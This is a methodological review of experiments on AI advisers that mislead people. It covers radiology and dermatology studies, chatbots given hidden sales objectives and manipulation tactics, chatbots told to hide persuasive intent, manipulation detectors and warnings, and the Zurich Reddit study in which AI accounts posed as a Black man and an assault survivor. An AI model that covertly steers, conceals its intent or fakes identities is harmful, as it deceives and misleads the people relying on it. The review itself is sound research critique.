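The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes the clearest comparison, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

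| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Misleading effect against correct suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Long experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. They may have done better than the others because they resisted the suggestions more or because they were better at reading these images. A comparison with unaided readings would help to separate the two explanations. The supposed AI also gave only a rating, so the experiment doesn't show how radiologists would respond to an adviser that gave arguments for its rating.

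*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which wrong AI advice misled laypeople much more than doctors. In the first, 623 laypeople judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. When the AI was wrong and a language model explained its verdict, their accuracy was 21.1 percentage points lower than without AI. In the second, 153 primary care physicians named the skin disease in a photograph, and wrong advice made almost no difference to their accuracy.

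However, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Deferring to the AI lowers the score when a layperson gives up the right answer for the AI's wrong one, but not when a physician replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis. The physicians could therefore have adopted many of the AI's mistakes without any visible effect on their accuracy.

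Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as deferential if they answered incorrectly in every case where the AI was wrong. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. Columbia DBMI's article about the study, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, concludes that resilience increased directly with clinical experience.

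The evidence that students deferred more is weaker than it sounds. Each physician saw only two or three cases that the AI got wrong. Someone who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would still miss all of those cases about three times in four, and would then be classed as deferential. The students may therefore have deferred more or just known less dermatology.

In the same study, among physicians who received the language model's explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher for those who saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis. But the study divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, or about 19 in each, so this difference amounts to three or four people. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's is a sensible precaution, but this result is weak evidence that it reduces deference.

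None of these experiments gave professionals and laypeople the same task, and all of them are from medicine. Other professions may differ in how easily people can check the advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. A lawyer can look up a court case that an AI has cited, but a radiologist often has no quick way to confirm what a shadow on an image is. The 50 specialists in causal inference mostly went along with their AI agent, which shows that experts outside medicine can be steered too, but neither of their options was wrong. The fund experiment didn't test whether professional financial advisers could be misled, because they were the ones giving the advice.

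### Differences between countries

Akbulut and colleagues ran their studies with 3,590 people in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. They measured four outcomes in each of three domains and compared the countries in pairs. India differed significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Britain and the United States differed from each other in only 5 of 12. (The main text says that 9 of 14 British-American comparisons showed no significant difference, but the full list contains 12, of which 7 showed none.)

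These tests combined the people who had talked to the AI with those who had only read information cards. They therefore compare how often people in each country changed their minds or committed money, and don't show whether the AI influenced Indians differently. Suppose that in one country 10% of people donate after reading the cards and 20% after talking to the AI, while in another the figures are 40% and 50%. Donation rates are 30 points higher in the second country, but the AI adds 10 points in both.

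Something like this may have happened with the commitments. Indian participants were more likely to commit money or agree to act in the health and policy studies, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. They also discussed different policies and chose between different funds, and their bonus in the policy studies was ₹180 instead of £3 or $3. To find out whether the AI's influence varies by country, researchers would have to compare the difference between the AI and card groups across countries, preferably using the same materials.

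An experiment with random assignment can show that an adviser is able to mislead people, even if all the participants come from one country. But random assignment doesn't make the participants representative of other populations, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. For example, suppose a misleading adviser lowers the share of correct choices by 10 percentage points among regular AI users and by 30 among everyone else, compared with no advice. A sample with 80% regular users would show an effect of 14 points, but the effect in a population with 40% regular users would be 22 points. Researchers can reweight their results to correct for this if they know which trait matters, have measured it, and have enough participants of each type.

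### Who is really answering?

Many of these studies recruit through online panels such as Prolific, whose members complete studies for pay. Some members give the tasks little attention, which can bias the measured effect in either direction. People who choose between two options at random are right half the time whatever the adviser says. If a fifth of participants did this, misleading advice that truly lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points compared with no advice would appear to lower it by 24. People who accept every recommendation to save effort would make the effect look larger than it is among attentive participants.

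Others may ask a second AI for help. In a no-advice arm, some of the "unaided" answers then come from a chatbot. If the adviser has a hidden objective, the second AI gives participants an honest opinion that the researchers don't know about. Some respondents might be software that completes studies for the payment, in which case the experiment partly measures how one AI responds to another. Attention checks can catch careless people, but a capable language model may pass them easily.

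The results of the fund experiment limit how common such help can have been. GPT-5 mini almost always found the better fund when asked neutrally, but only 28.1% of the unaided investors for whom Provider A was better chose it. So at most about 28% of that group could have used an equally accurate AI and followed its answer. The true share was probably much lower, since some people must have found the right fund by themselves or by luck.

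Greubel and colleagues also worried that their human advisers might have pasted in text from a chatbot, which would have made the comparison between human and AI advice meaningless. The humans' messages varied more in style and were, on average, easier to read than the AI's, which the researchers took as tentative evidence against wholesale copying. But a comparison of averages could miss a minority who copied, in which case the experiment may have underestimated how much more persuasive the AI was than unaided human advisers.

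### What exclusions do to the sample

To improve data quality, researchers usually remove participants who fail checks. In the fund experiment, excluding 498 of the 4,198 recruits (12%) made the benchmark fairer but also changed the population. The results describe people who could follow the instructions and stayed to the end, but real banks also sell funds to customers who don't understand the fees.

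A rough calculation shows how much these exclusions could matter. Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot's misleading effect was 29 points. Suppose that 12% of investors were excluded (the published figure includes people in other roles) and that the effect among them would have been 50 points. Including them would have raised the overall effect to about 32 points, or lowered it to about 26 if they had been impossible to mislead. Exclusions on this scale can't account for the main result, but they could hide a small, especially vulnerable group.

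Eligibility rules can have a similar effect before a study begins. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all finished a 20-hour course on AI, and doctors who complete such a course may be keener on AI than their colleagues.

### Many volunteers or a few professionals?

When Greubel and colleagues were recruiting, Prolific listed only about 2,400 financial advisers. They recruited 200, partly because investors would have waited too long to be matched if there had been more. A study of whether AI misleads the advisers themselves could recruit enough of them to detect a large effect, but detecting a fall of 5 points would take about 3,000 people, more than Prolific listed. Every pilot would also leave fewer advisers to recruit, because those who have been debriefed know what to look for next time.

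The advisers on such a list may not be typical either. Prolific members report their own occupations, and participants in the fund experiment earned about £19 an hour, which may not attract many successful financial advisers. Recruiting through hospitals or firms avoids some of these problems, but it usually produces small samples. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a study of rare blood disorders, found that physicians' answers often failed to improve or got worse after a biased AI response. It put the odds ratio at 46, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 6 to 5,868, so the size of the effect is almost unknown even though its direction is clear.

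Small samples are even less useful for comparing professionals with one another. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* found no significant difference in how much AI help benefited physicians of different seniority, but it included only 42 physicians, so it may have missed a real difference.

Researchers can use both laypeople and professionals. A large online sample is good for comparing several advisers or warnings, where the groups need to be big and the participants' occupation matters less. Professionals, who are scarce, can then take part in the one or two comparisons that matter most for their work. Giving laypeople the same task, with wrong advice and with no advice, would show whether professional expertise protects people against wrong advice or only raises the score they get without advice.

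## How suspicious are participants, and how should suspicion be measured?

Most people don't check advice closely unless something makes them doubt the adviser. Researchers therefore often report a suspicion rate, the share of participants who say that the adviser had a motive of its own. This figure means very little without the false-alarm rate, which is the suspicion rate among participants whose adviser was honest. If 30% of people with a misleading adviser are suspicious, they may have noticed something in the conversation, or 30% of people may be suspicious of any adviser, even an honest one.

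The same problem arises when people have to guess whether they are talking to a machine. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues gave some participants a human adviser and others an AI, without saying which. Of those who had talked to the AI, 94% identified it as one, but 53% of those who had talked to a person also thought it was an AI, so the 94% figure alone overstates how well participants could tell the two apart.

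### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Psychologists analyse such judgements with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they report suspicion. The table applies the theory's terms to the purchase decisions in the preprint by Sabour and colleagues. It compares the neutral adviser with the one that had both a hidden objective and a list of manipulation tactics. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

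| | Participant mentioned a motive | Participant didn't mention one |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading adviser (38 people) | 11 hits | 27 misses |
| Neutral adviser (40 people) | 0 false alarms | 40 correct rejections |

The hit rate is 29% (11 of 38) and the false-alarm rate is 0%. Sensitivity, written *d*′, combines the two rates:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 16% becomes about −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d*′ of 0 means people can't tell the advisers apart.

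Suppose one group has 30% hits and 5% false alarms, and another has 60% hits and 19% false alarms. Both have a *d*′ of about 1.1. The second group suspects misleading advisers twice as often but is no better at telling them from honest ones, because it also accuses honest advisers more often. A study that reported only hits would make the second group look much more perceptive.

### What participants said without being asked

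Sabour and colleagues didn't ask participants whether the adviser had an ulterior motive, but some mentioned it in their feedback.

| Adviser | Purchases: mentioned a motive | Purchases: found it helpful | Emotional dilemmas: mentioned a motive | Emotional dilemmas: found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 97.5% | 2.5% | 87.1% |
| Hidden objective | 13.2% | 86.8% | 8.1% | 86.4% |
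| Hidden objective plus tactics | 28.9% | 78.9% | 9.7% | 75.6% |

The suspicion rates differed by more than chance would readily explain for purchases but not for the emotional dilemmas, so there is little evidence that participants facing the dilemmas could tell a misleading adviser from a neutral one. The list of tactics may have made the adviser easier to spot without making it more effective, but the increase for purchases was only from 5 people to 11, which could be due to chance.

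Helpfulness ratings are a poor substitute for a measure of suspicion, although Sabour and colleagues take high ratings as a sign that most people were unaware of the manipulation. Of the 38 people making purchases with the tactic-equipped adviser, 30 called it helpful and 11 mentioned a motive, so at least three did both.

The false-alarm rate of 0% is also uncertain. By the rule of three, finding no cases among 40 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7.5%. With a hit rate of 29%, *d*′ would be about 1.8 if the false-alarm rate were 1%, but only 0.9 if it were 7.5%.

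### How and when to ask

Unprompted remarks probably understate suspicion, since people may have doubts and not mention them. A direct question picks up more of these doubts, but it also suggests that there was something to notice, so it is likely to raise both hits and false alarms.

In the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues asked people, after they had chosen a book, whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. When the chatbot had actively promoted certain titles, 22.3% said yes. In two other arms, the promoted books were only listed first, either in ordinary search results or among the chatbot's recommendations. The published figures imply that about 12% and 10% in those arms reported bias. Every arm promoted something, so these aren't true false-alarm rates, but they suggest that a good part of the 22.3% would have reported bias even without the chatbot's arguments.

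The researchers then asked those who had perceived bias to name the promoted products. One book in five was promoted, so random guesses would be right about 20% of the time. In the active-promotion arm, 80% of the books people named were promoted, compared with 24% in the search arm. Most people who reported bias in the chatbot's sales pitch had evidently noticed real bias, while those in the search arm did little better than guessing.

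In another arm, the chatbot was told to hide its persuasive intent. Only 14.6% of people reported bias, but the chatbot also persuaded fewer of them, with 40.7% choosing a promoted book instead of 61.2%. Relative to the arm where the chatbot only listed promoted books first, concealment cut both the extra sales and the extra reports of bias to about 40% of what they had been, so people also had less influence to notice.

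If researchers ask about hidden motives before the final choice, the question may make people more careful and shrink the misleading effect. If they ask afterwards, people may reinterpret the conversation based on how the decision turned out. A reasonable compromise is to wait until after the choice, start with an open question before any disclosure, as Smith and colleagues did, and only then ask about hidden motives. Researchers can also ask a random subset of participants about hidden motives before the choice, to test whether asking changes what people choose.

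Removing suspicious participants from the analysis can distort the result, however suspicion is measured. Suppose 100 people get an honest adviser and another 100 get a misleading one. In the honest group, nobody becomes suspicious and 70 people choose correctly. In the misleading group, 30 people become suspicious, and 24 of them choose correctly, as do 28 of the other 70. The misleading adviser therefore reduces correct choices by 18 percentage points (70% minus 52%). Dropping the 30 suspicious people raises the measured effect to 30 points (70% minus 40%), because it removes the most careful people from the misleading group but not from the honest group.

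### What sets the baseline

According to truth-default theory, proposed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, people assume that others are honest until something prompts them to doubt it. The prompt might be an obvious motive to lie, a claim that contradicts what they know, or a warning from someone else. Experiments can supply such prompts before the adviser writes anything.

Jones and colleagues mentioned deception in the consent form, warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct, and urged them to think critically. Even so, in the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it on the first question. The researchers think trust in these advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. The warnings didn't remove participants' default assumption of honesty, but because every participant was warned, the experiment can't show how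 much the warnings weakened it.

Recruitment can also affect how suspicious participants are. Salvi and colleagues accepted only people who had told Prolific they were willing to take part in studies involving deception. Such people may be more alert to tricks than the average shopper, or so used to them that they no longer care.

Participants also try to guess what a study is about. If they then behave as they think the researchers want, or as they think will make them look good, the result contains a demand effect, which could raise or lower the measured misleading effect. One person might follow the adviser because that seems to be what the study is for, while another might reject good advice to avoid looking gullible.

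Researchers can measure how much suspicion the consent form and instructions create by themselves by giving the same ones to a group whose AI is honest. To learn how suspicious people would be without them, researchers would have to vary the wording at random, within what an ethics committee allows.

### Mistaken or dishonest?

A person can notice that an adviser is unreliable without suspecting that it is misleading them on purpose. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants saw the correct answers and then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how often the adviser had made incorrect statements. They used the same scale to rate how likely two explanations were: that the adviser had made errors, and that it had instructions to argue for a wrong answer.

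| Adviser's record on the first four questions | How often it was wrong | Made errors | Had instructions to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Right half the time | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Always wrong | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

People judged the adviser's record fairly accurately but thought error and deceit were about equally likely. The adviser had in fact been following instructions to defend wrong answers. Jones and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling ignorance from malice, and worry that people will assume an AI working against them is making innocent mistakes.

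The ratings support a narrower conclusion, because the experiment had no adviser that was wrong by accident. If people had also rated an honest but incompetent adviser 5.9 for deceit, their suspicion would reflect only the number of wrong answers, whereas a rating of 3 would mean they were quite good at detecting bad intent. The 4.2 for the adviser with a perfect record isn't a false-alarm rate either, because that adviser later argued for a wrong answer on the fifth question with about half of its participants.

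Even justified doubts didn't always protect people, so the share who are suspicious doesn't measure the share who are safe. Participants rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% accepted its answer to the last question, which they had been unsure about from the start. In the third experiment, people who never learned the correct answers rated a consistently wrong adviser as more deceptive than a consistently right one. When each adviser then argued for a false answer, the consistently wrong one persuaded 48% of people and the consistently right one persuaded 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

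### Most alarms are false when manipulation is rare

Suppose people suspect 29% of misleading advisers and 1% of honest ones. The share of their suspicions that are correct then depends on how common misleading advisers are.

| | 1 misleading conversation in 1,000 | Half of conversations misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Misleading conversations | 100 | 500 |
| Hits (29%) | 29 | 145 |
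| Honest conversations | 99,900 | 500 |
| False alarms (1%) | 999 | 5 |
| Share of suspicions that are correct | 3% | 97% |

People are equally good at detecting manipulation in both columns. In the study where half the advisers mislead, someone who feels suspicious should almost always act on that feeling. Where only one conversation in 1,000 is misleading, the same feeling is wrong 97% of the time. Participants may therefore be too trusting in an experiment because they bring in a level of trust that is sensible in everyday life.

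The share of suspicions that are correct also depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 7.5%, which the results from Sabour and colleagues don't rule out, only about 0.4% of suspicions would be correct when one conversation in 1,000 is misleading. Measuring such a low false-alarm rate precisely takes far more than 40 people with an honest adviser.

### Do warnings make people more accurate or only more distrustful?

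Several teams have tried to raise suspicion. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) tested an animated dog that sat beside a chat window and barked when a separate AI model detected manipulation. The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 messages followed a manipulative script, with tactics such as flattery, favouring a brand and claiming to have human memories.

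Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the ten scripted messages. Some of them may still have been suspicious. Flagging took effort in the middle of another task, and when participants later rated how much manipulation had been present, the group averages were between 3.1 and 3.6 out of 7. The flagging rate also covers only the scripted messages, so it measures how often participants caught manipulation but not how often they flagged harmless messages.

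The warnings affected choices more than they affected flagging. People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without warnings and 53.7% with warnings they could dismiss, but the dismissible warnings didn't lead them to flag significantly more messages or report greater awareness. When people had to type a reply to each warning, they followed 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from the rate without warnings.

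In one choice, the chatbot favoured a hotel with a lower rating and a higher price than its rival, so the better option was fairly clear. Half of the people without warnings chose the favoured hotel, compared with 13% of those with dismissible warnings. The people with these warnings chose better, but they may simply have distrusted whatever the chatbot recommended. To rule this out, Poonsiriwong and colleagues would need to show that people still accepted its good suggestions.

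The detector's mistakes make this question more pressing. Judged against the script, it caught about 87% of the manipulative messages in the group with dismissible warnings, but also flagged about 23% of the non-manipulative ones. Roughly two thirds of the warnings were correct. At the same error rates, if only one message in 1,000 were manipulative, fewer than one warning in 200 would be correct.

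Smith and colleagues avoided detector errors by having their manipulative chatbot adviser plan its tactic before writing each reply, and basing the warnings on that plan. After the third reply, participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags then marked the replies that used a tactic, and participants could open a tag to read an explanation and the hidden incentive. Among 488 people, those with this interface, called DISARM, moved 3.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 15.3 points for those without it.

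This is a large reduction, but both groups had a manipulative adviser, so the experiment can't show whether people became more discerning. They rated the adviser and its advice worse on all ten questions, including how capable it was, which may reflect general distrust. Some may also have reported a smaller change of belief because they had just read that the chatbot was manipulating them. A real product would also have no access to a manipulative adviser's plans. When the researchers used a language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels hardly matched those of human judges.

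In the e-book experiment, the warning and "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce how often people chose promoted books, but they roughly doubled the score for identifying those books, from 17.9% to 35.1% (people who reported no bias scored zero). Because the labels marked the promoted books, the higher score may show only that more people had read the labels. Some people may also have seen the labels but reported no bias because they didn't regard openly labelled promotion as bias. Salvi and colleagues had no arm in which people received the warning but the chatbot was impartial.

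An arm in which the AI gives good advice can change whether a warning counts as a success. Suppose a warning cuts acceptance of bad advice from 70% to 50%, and people who reject advice always choose the other of two options. If acceptance of good advice stays at 90%, the warning clearly helps. If acceptance of good advice falls from 90% to 70%, the warning has no effect on the share of correct choices when half of the advice is bad, and lowers it from 84% to 68% when only a tenth is bad.

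## How close are the tasks to real decisions?

Most participants in these studies cannot look up a claim they doubt, ask a friend about it or put the decision off until the next day, as they could outside an experiment. This reduces the tasks' ecological validity, which is how closely the task and setting resemble the decisions to which the result is applied. The size of the reduction depends on the decision, because answering a quiz question after a few minutes with a chatbot is much more like settling an argument in a pub than choosing a pension.

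The table splits ecological validity into seven parts that a reader can check in any study's methods. The last column gives the probable direction of the error. These directions are judgements, because researchers have rarely varied the parts at random.

| Part | Typical experiment | Misleading effect compared with real decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Invented products, or questions people have never thought about | Probably larger |
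| Time | People decide as soon as the chat ends | Probably larger |
| Other sources | Forbidden, or not worth the trouble | Larger, perhaps by less than one would expect |
| Colleagues | People decide alone | Larger, unless colleagues use the same AI |
| Repeated use | One session with an unknown adviser | Could be larger or smaller |
| Feedback | People rarely learn whether earlier advice was right | Larger if real users would soon find out, otherwise about the same |
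| Consequences | A few pence or nothing | Probably somewhat larger |

Most of the entries are "larger", partly because the list mainly covers things that protect people. But a real system might have advantages that an experimental adviser lacks, such as months of earlier conversations to draw on, and these would have the opposite effect.

The evidence on whether familiarity with a subject helps people resist persuasion is mixed. In all four experiments by Jones and colleagues, people were harder to persuade when they were more confident in their first answer, so an adviser can probably persuade people more easily when a task uses invented funds. But in the first three experiments, people who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting persuasion, although their first answers in those subjects were more accurate.

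Time limits don't seem to matter much, since participants in the first experiment used an average of only 1.2 of their five minutes per question. But the researchers recorded the new answer straight after the conversation, which left no time to reconsider, so nobody knows how many people would have changed their minds back by the next morning.

Colleagues could catch many of the mistakes that misleading advice causes. If an AI assistant would mislead 30 people in 100 and a colleague caught half of the resulting mistakes, 15 would remain. But a colleague who asked the same assistant the same question might catch hardly any.

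### Do people learn to distrust a bad adviser?

Jones and colleagues tested repeated use and feedback in four experiments with 1,057 people. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. In the first three experiments, the questions were hard enough that people did no better than guessing.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. On the first four, the adviser was right every time, some of the time or never, and it agreed with the participant on two of them. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The share of people who switched answers on the fifth question shows how much they still relied on the adviser after seeing its record.

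Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. Jones and colleagues ran these two experiments at different times, so in the third they randomly assigned who got this feedback. They also gave half of the participants a single line naming the supposedly correct answer instead of a conversation. In the fourth, everyone got feedback, and the adviser was either an AI or another participant with the same instructions to persuade.

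| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Switched if adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | Hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | Hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

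People who got feedback relied much less on an AI that had been wrong. Four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference to how much people relied on the AI when they got no feedback, and the gap between 48% and 38% in the third experiment could be due to chance.

People without feedback rejected a fair amount of false advice. On the first four questions of the third experiment, the AI persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet they still trusted the adviser as much as anyone else did when they reached the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

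Conversations persuaded more people than hints did (42% against 17% overall). A good record made both more persuasive, and the researchers found no clear difference in how much. People may simply learn from feedback whether a source is usually right or usually wrong, as they would with a weather forecast, without forming a relationship with the chatbot.

That explanation fits the human advisers less well. Across all conversations in the fourth experiment, people agreed with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time, and a perfect record did little to help the human advisers. They often had to defend answers they didn't understand. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. For example, one said that helium lets a balloon defy gravity. Being right may not have earned them much credit when their reasons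 were poor.

These results suggest that repeated use protects people only when they soon find out whether the advice was good. A cook learns within the hour that a recipe was wrong, but someone saving for retirement may not learn for decades that the advice was bad, and then can't tell whether the adviser or the market was to blame. An experiment without feedback is more realistic for decisions like that. All five conversations also took place in a single session, which is very different from using the same assistant every day for a year.

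### Why the rates differ so much between experiments

Without feedback, the consistently wrong adviser persuaded 89% of people in the second experiment and 48% in the third. Most of that gap comes from how the researchers picked the fifth question. In the first two experiments, they chose one the participant had been least sure about, with an average confidence of 21% to 23%. In the third, they chose the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

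Someone who has no idea might pick the other option on a second try without any persuasion. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of this as:

(1 − *c*)/2

Here *c* is the person's initial confidence, from 0 to 1. One way to understand the formula is to assume that the person knows their answer with probability *c* and otherwise guesses. A guess between two options differs from the initial answer half the time, so the probability of switching by chance is (1 − *c*) × ½. This falls from ½ for someone completely unsure to 0 for someone certain.

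The formula gives about 39% at 23% confidence and about 3% at 95%. The consistently wrong adviser beat chance by about 50 percentage points in the second experiment (89 − 39) and 45 in the third (48 − 3), which is a much smaller gap between experiments than the raw rates suggest. But an adviser in the second experiment could have beaten chance by at most 61 points, and this one came near that limit, so unsure people were still easier to persuade.

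The choice of question also affected results within the first experiment. Among people who disagreed with the consistently wrong adviser, the share it persuaded fell from 56% on the first question to 35% on the fourth, as they received more feedback. The share rose to 61% on the fifth because people had little idea of the answer, not because they had regained trust in the adviser. They had been about 91% sure of their answers to the first four questions.

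The baseline was assumed rather than measured. People who say they are 20% confident may stick to their answer more often than the formula implies, out of habit or a wish to seem consistent. If so, subtracting the baseline underestimates the adviser's effect. A group that answered twice with no adviser would have provided a measured baseline.

Jones and colleagues say they picked the least certain question to make any effect as large as possible. This choice may also be closer to real life, since they point out that people mostly consult chatbots about things they don't know. The first two experiments are the better guide to that kind of use, while the third is a guide to cases where a chatbot contradicts something a person was sure of.

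### When people are free to check

Jones and colleagues told participants not to use search engines or textbooks, and across the four experiments they dropped 25 people who admitted consulting outside sources. Akbulut and colleagues kept participants in the browser window so they would not find out that the charities were invented. Such rules make sure the conversation is the only influence on the answer, but they stop people from checking other sources, the most obvious defence against a misleading adviser.

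In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let participants check a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six factual questions, each with the chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot was right on three and wrong on three. A button next to each answer opened Google's search results, and participants could also use any other website or chatbot. They knew that a browser extension was recording which pages they visited.

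Of the 199 participants, 82 looked at ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether they checked. Participants who thought a question was hard for a chatbot were somewhat more likely to look elsewhere, but most of the variation was between individuals.

People who checked more ordinary websites were no more accurate. But Yazan and colleagues had picked questions on which web sources conflict, and made the chatbot's wrong answer the most common misleading one in the search results, so someone who searched could easily find a page that repeated the mistake. This is realistic for a chatbot that gets its errors from the web, but a claim that an adviser has made up to sell something should be easier to expose.

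The answer key is also disputable for at least one question, which asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The key lists France in 2009 as correct and the chatbot's answer, Estonia in 2000, as an error. Yazan and colleagues note that the answer depends on the wording, and participants did worse on this question than on any other.

People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate than those who didn't. This could be because a second AI is good at sorting through conflicting pages, or because people who consult one are more careful anyway. Participants did no better on questions where they consulted more AI sources than they usually did, which slightly favours the second explanation.

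Every group had access to other sources, so the experiment can't show how much that access reduced the misleading effect. As a rough illustration, if half of the investors in the fund experiment had sought a second opinion, and this had corrected half of those among them whom the chatbot would otherwise have misled, the misleading effect compared with no advice would have fallen from 29 points to about 22.

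The fall would be smaller if most people who check would have resisted anyway. Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other sources. But they measured trust at the end, so some participants may have trusted chatbots less because checking had just exposed several mistakes.

Fewer people would probably check at all outside a study. These participants had practised with the search button in a tutorial and knew the researchers could see where they went. Many others dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension.

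### A verification button inside the chat

Checking might become more common if it took only one click. Liao and Sundar tested this with 477 people in *Chat but Verify*, and Penn State published an account of the experiment in September 2026. Participants believed they were trying out a new AI health assistant. They sent it one question from a prepared list and got a false answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

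*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which an assistant wrote in either a more or a less conversational style. Each participant was given either no help with checking, a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a button they could click to check it, or a button they had to click before going on. Nearly half of those with the optional button used it. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, not among those who saw just the icon. People found the more conversational assistant more credible, even when its claims were absurd.

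Results from people who chose to click are weak evidence that the button works, because people who already doubted the answer were probably the most likely to click. The compulsory button is a fairer test, since everyone in that group had to use it. Every answer was false, so the button may only have made people more distrustful in general. The researchers measured how credible people found the information, so the study doesn't show how many would have acted on it.

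*Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment, in which people judge examples whose features vary at random. Here too, cues to verify an AI search result didn't on their own make people more likely to check it, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. They checked mainly when they already had doubts. People might therefore check a misleading adviser less often if it cites respectable sources than if it cites none.

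### Why the stakes stay low

Researchers with the budget can add search engines and feedback to an experiment, but they can't add serious consequences without harming participants. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they look for small losses as a sign of larger risks. The EU's ban on manipulative AI concerns significant harm, and a developer can't ethically test directly whether its system causes such harm.

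Precautions that protect participants also affect the result. Sabour and colleagues excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions or were receiving treatment, which is sensible in a study that steers people towards blaming themselves for a quarrel. But if people in poor mental health are easier to mislead, the experiment leaves out the people who could be harmed most, and the measured effect is smaller than it would be among everyone who uses chatbots.

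Using invented products and organisations also protects participants, since they can't take a harmful supplement that doesn't exist. Akbulut and colleagues told participants in the finance studies that they were testing a new investment platform. They also said that a replay of past market data would decide what happened to any bonus participants staked, but no replay took place. Sabour and colleagues left out brand names so that existing loyalties wouldn't influence the ratings. In a shop, though, a trusted brand is one of the main things that can protect people from a bad recommendation, and Sabour's participants didn't have that protection.

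Debriefing after the session is meant to undo the adviser's influence. Sabour and colleagues explained the purpose of the study, named the best option in each scenario and gave participants someone to contact. Jones and colleagues gave participants the correct answers to all the questions. Akbulut and colleagues required participants to pass a quiz on the debriefing. Passing shows that a person understood the explanation, but not that the false belief has gone or that it won't come back in a month, when the person has forgotten where it came from. Researchers could test this by asking participants about the belief again, right after the debriefing and some weeks later.

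### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided most of these compromises by not telling anyone there was an experiment. They worked on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind, even partly, awards the commenter a "delta". The Decoder reports that the researchers' AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 deltas.

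By the standards of the table above, this study was unusually realistic. People discussed their own opinions for as long as they liked, and they could consult the whole internet and many other commenters. iAfrica reported that, in a draft of the findings, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones and users never suggested that an AI might have written them.

Even so, the result is hard to interpret. The comparison group was ordinary commenters, who may have replied to different posts and put in much less effort. Opinions on such a forum can also rarely be checked against a correct answer, so a delta isn't evidence that anyone was misled.

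An experiment on Reddit was realistic, but it deceived the forum's users. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator complains that the AI accounts falsely claimed to be a Black man and a survivor of sexual assault. The researchers also falsely told the AI that users had given informed consent. The moderators found out only after the experiment had ended, and made it public on 26 April 2025. By then, many people must have read the comments without replying, and nobody could have traced them all to debrief them.

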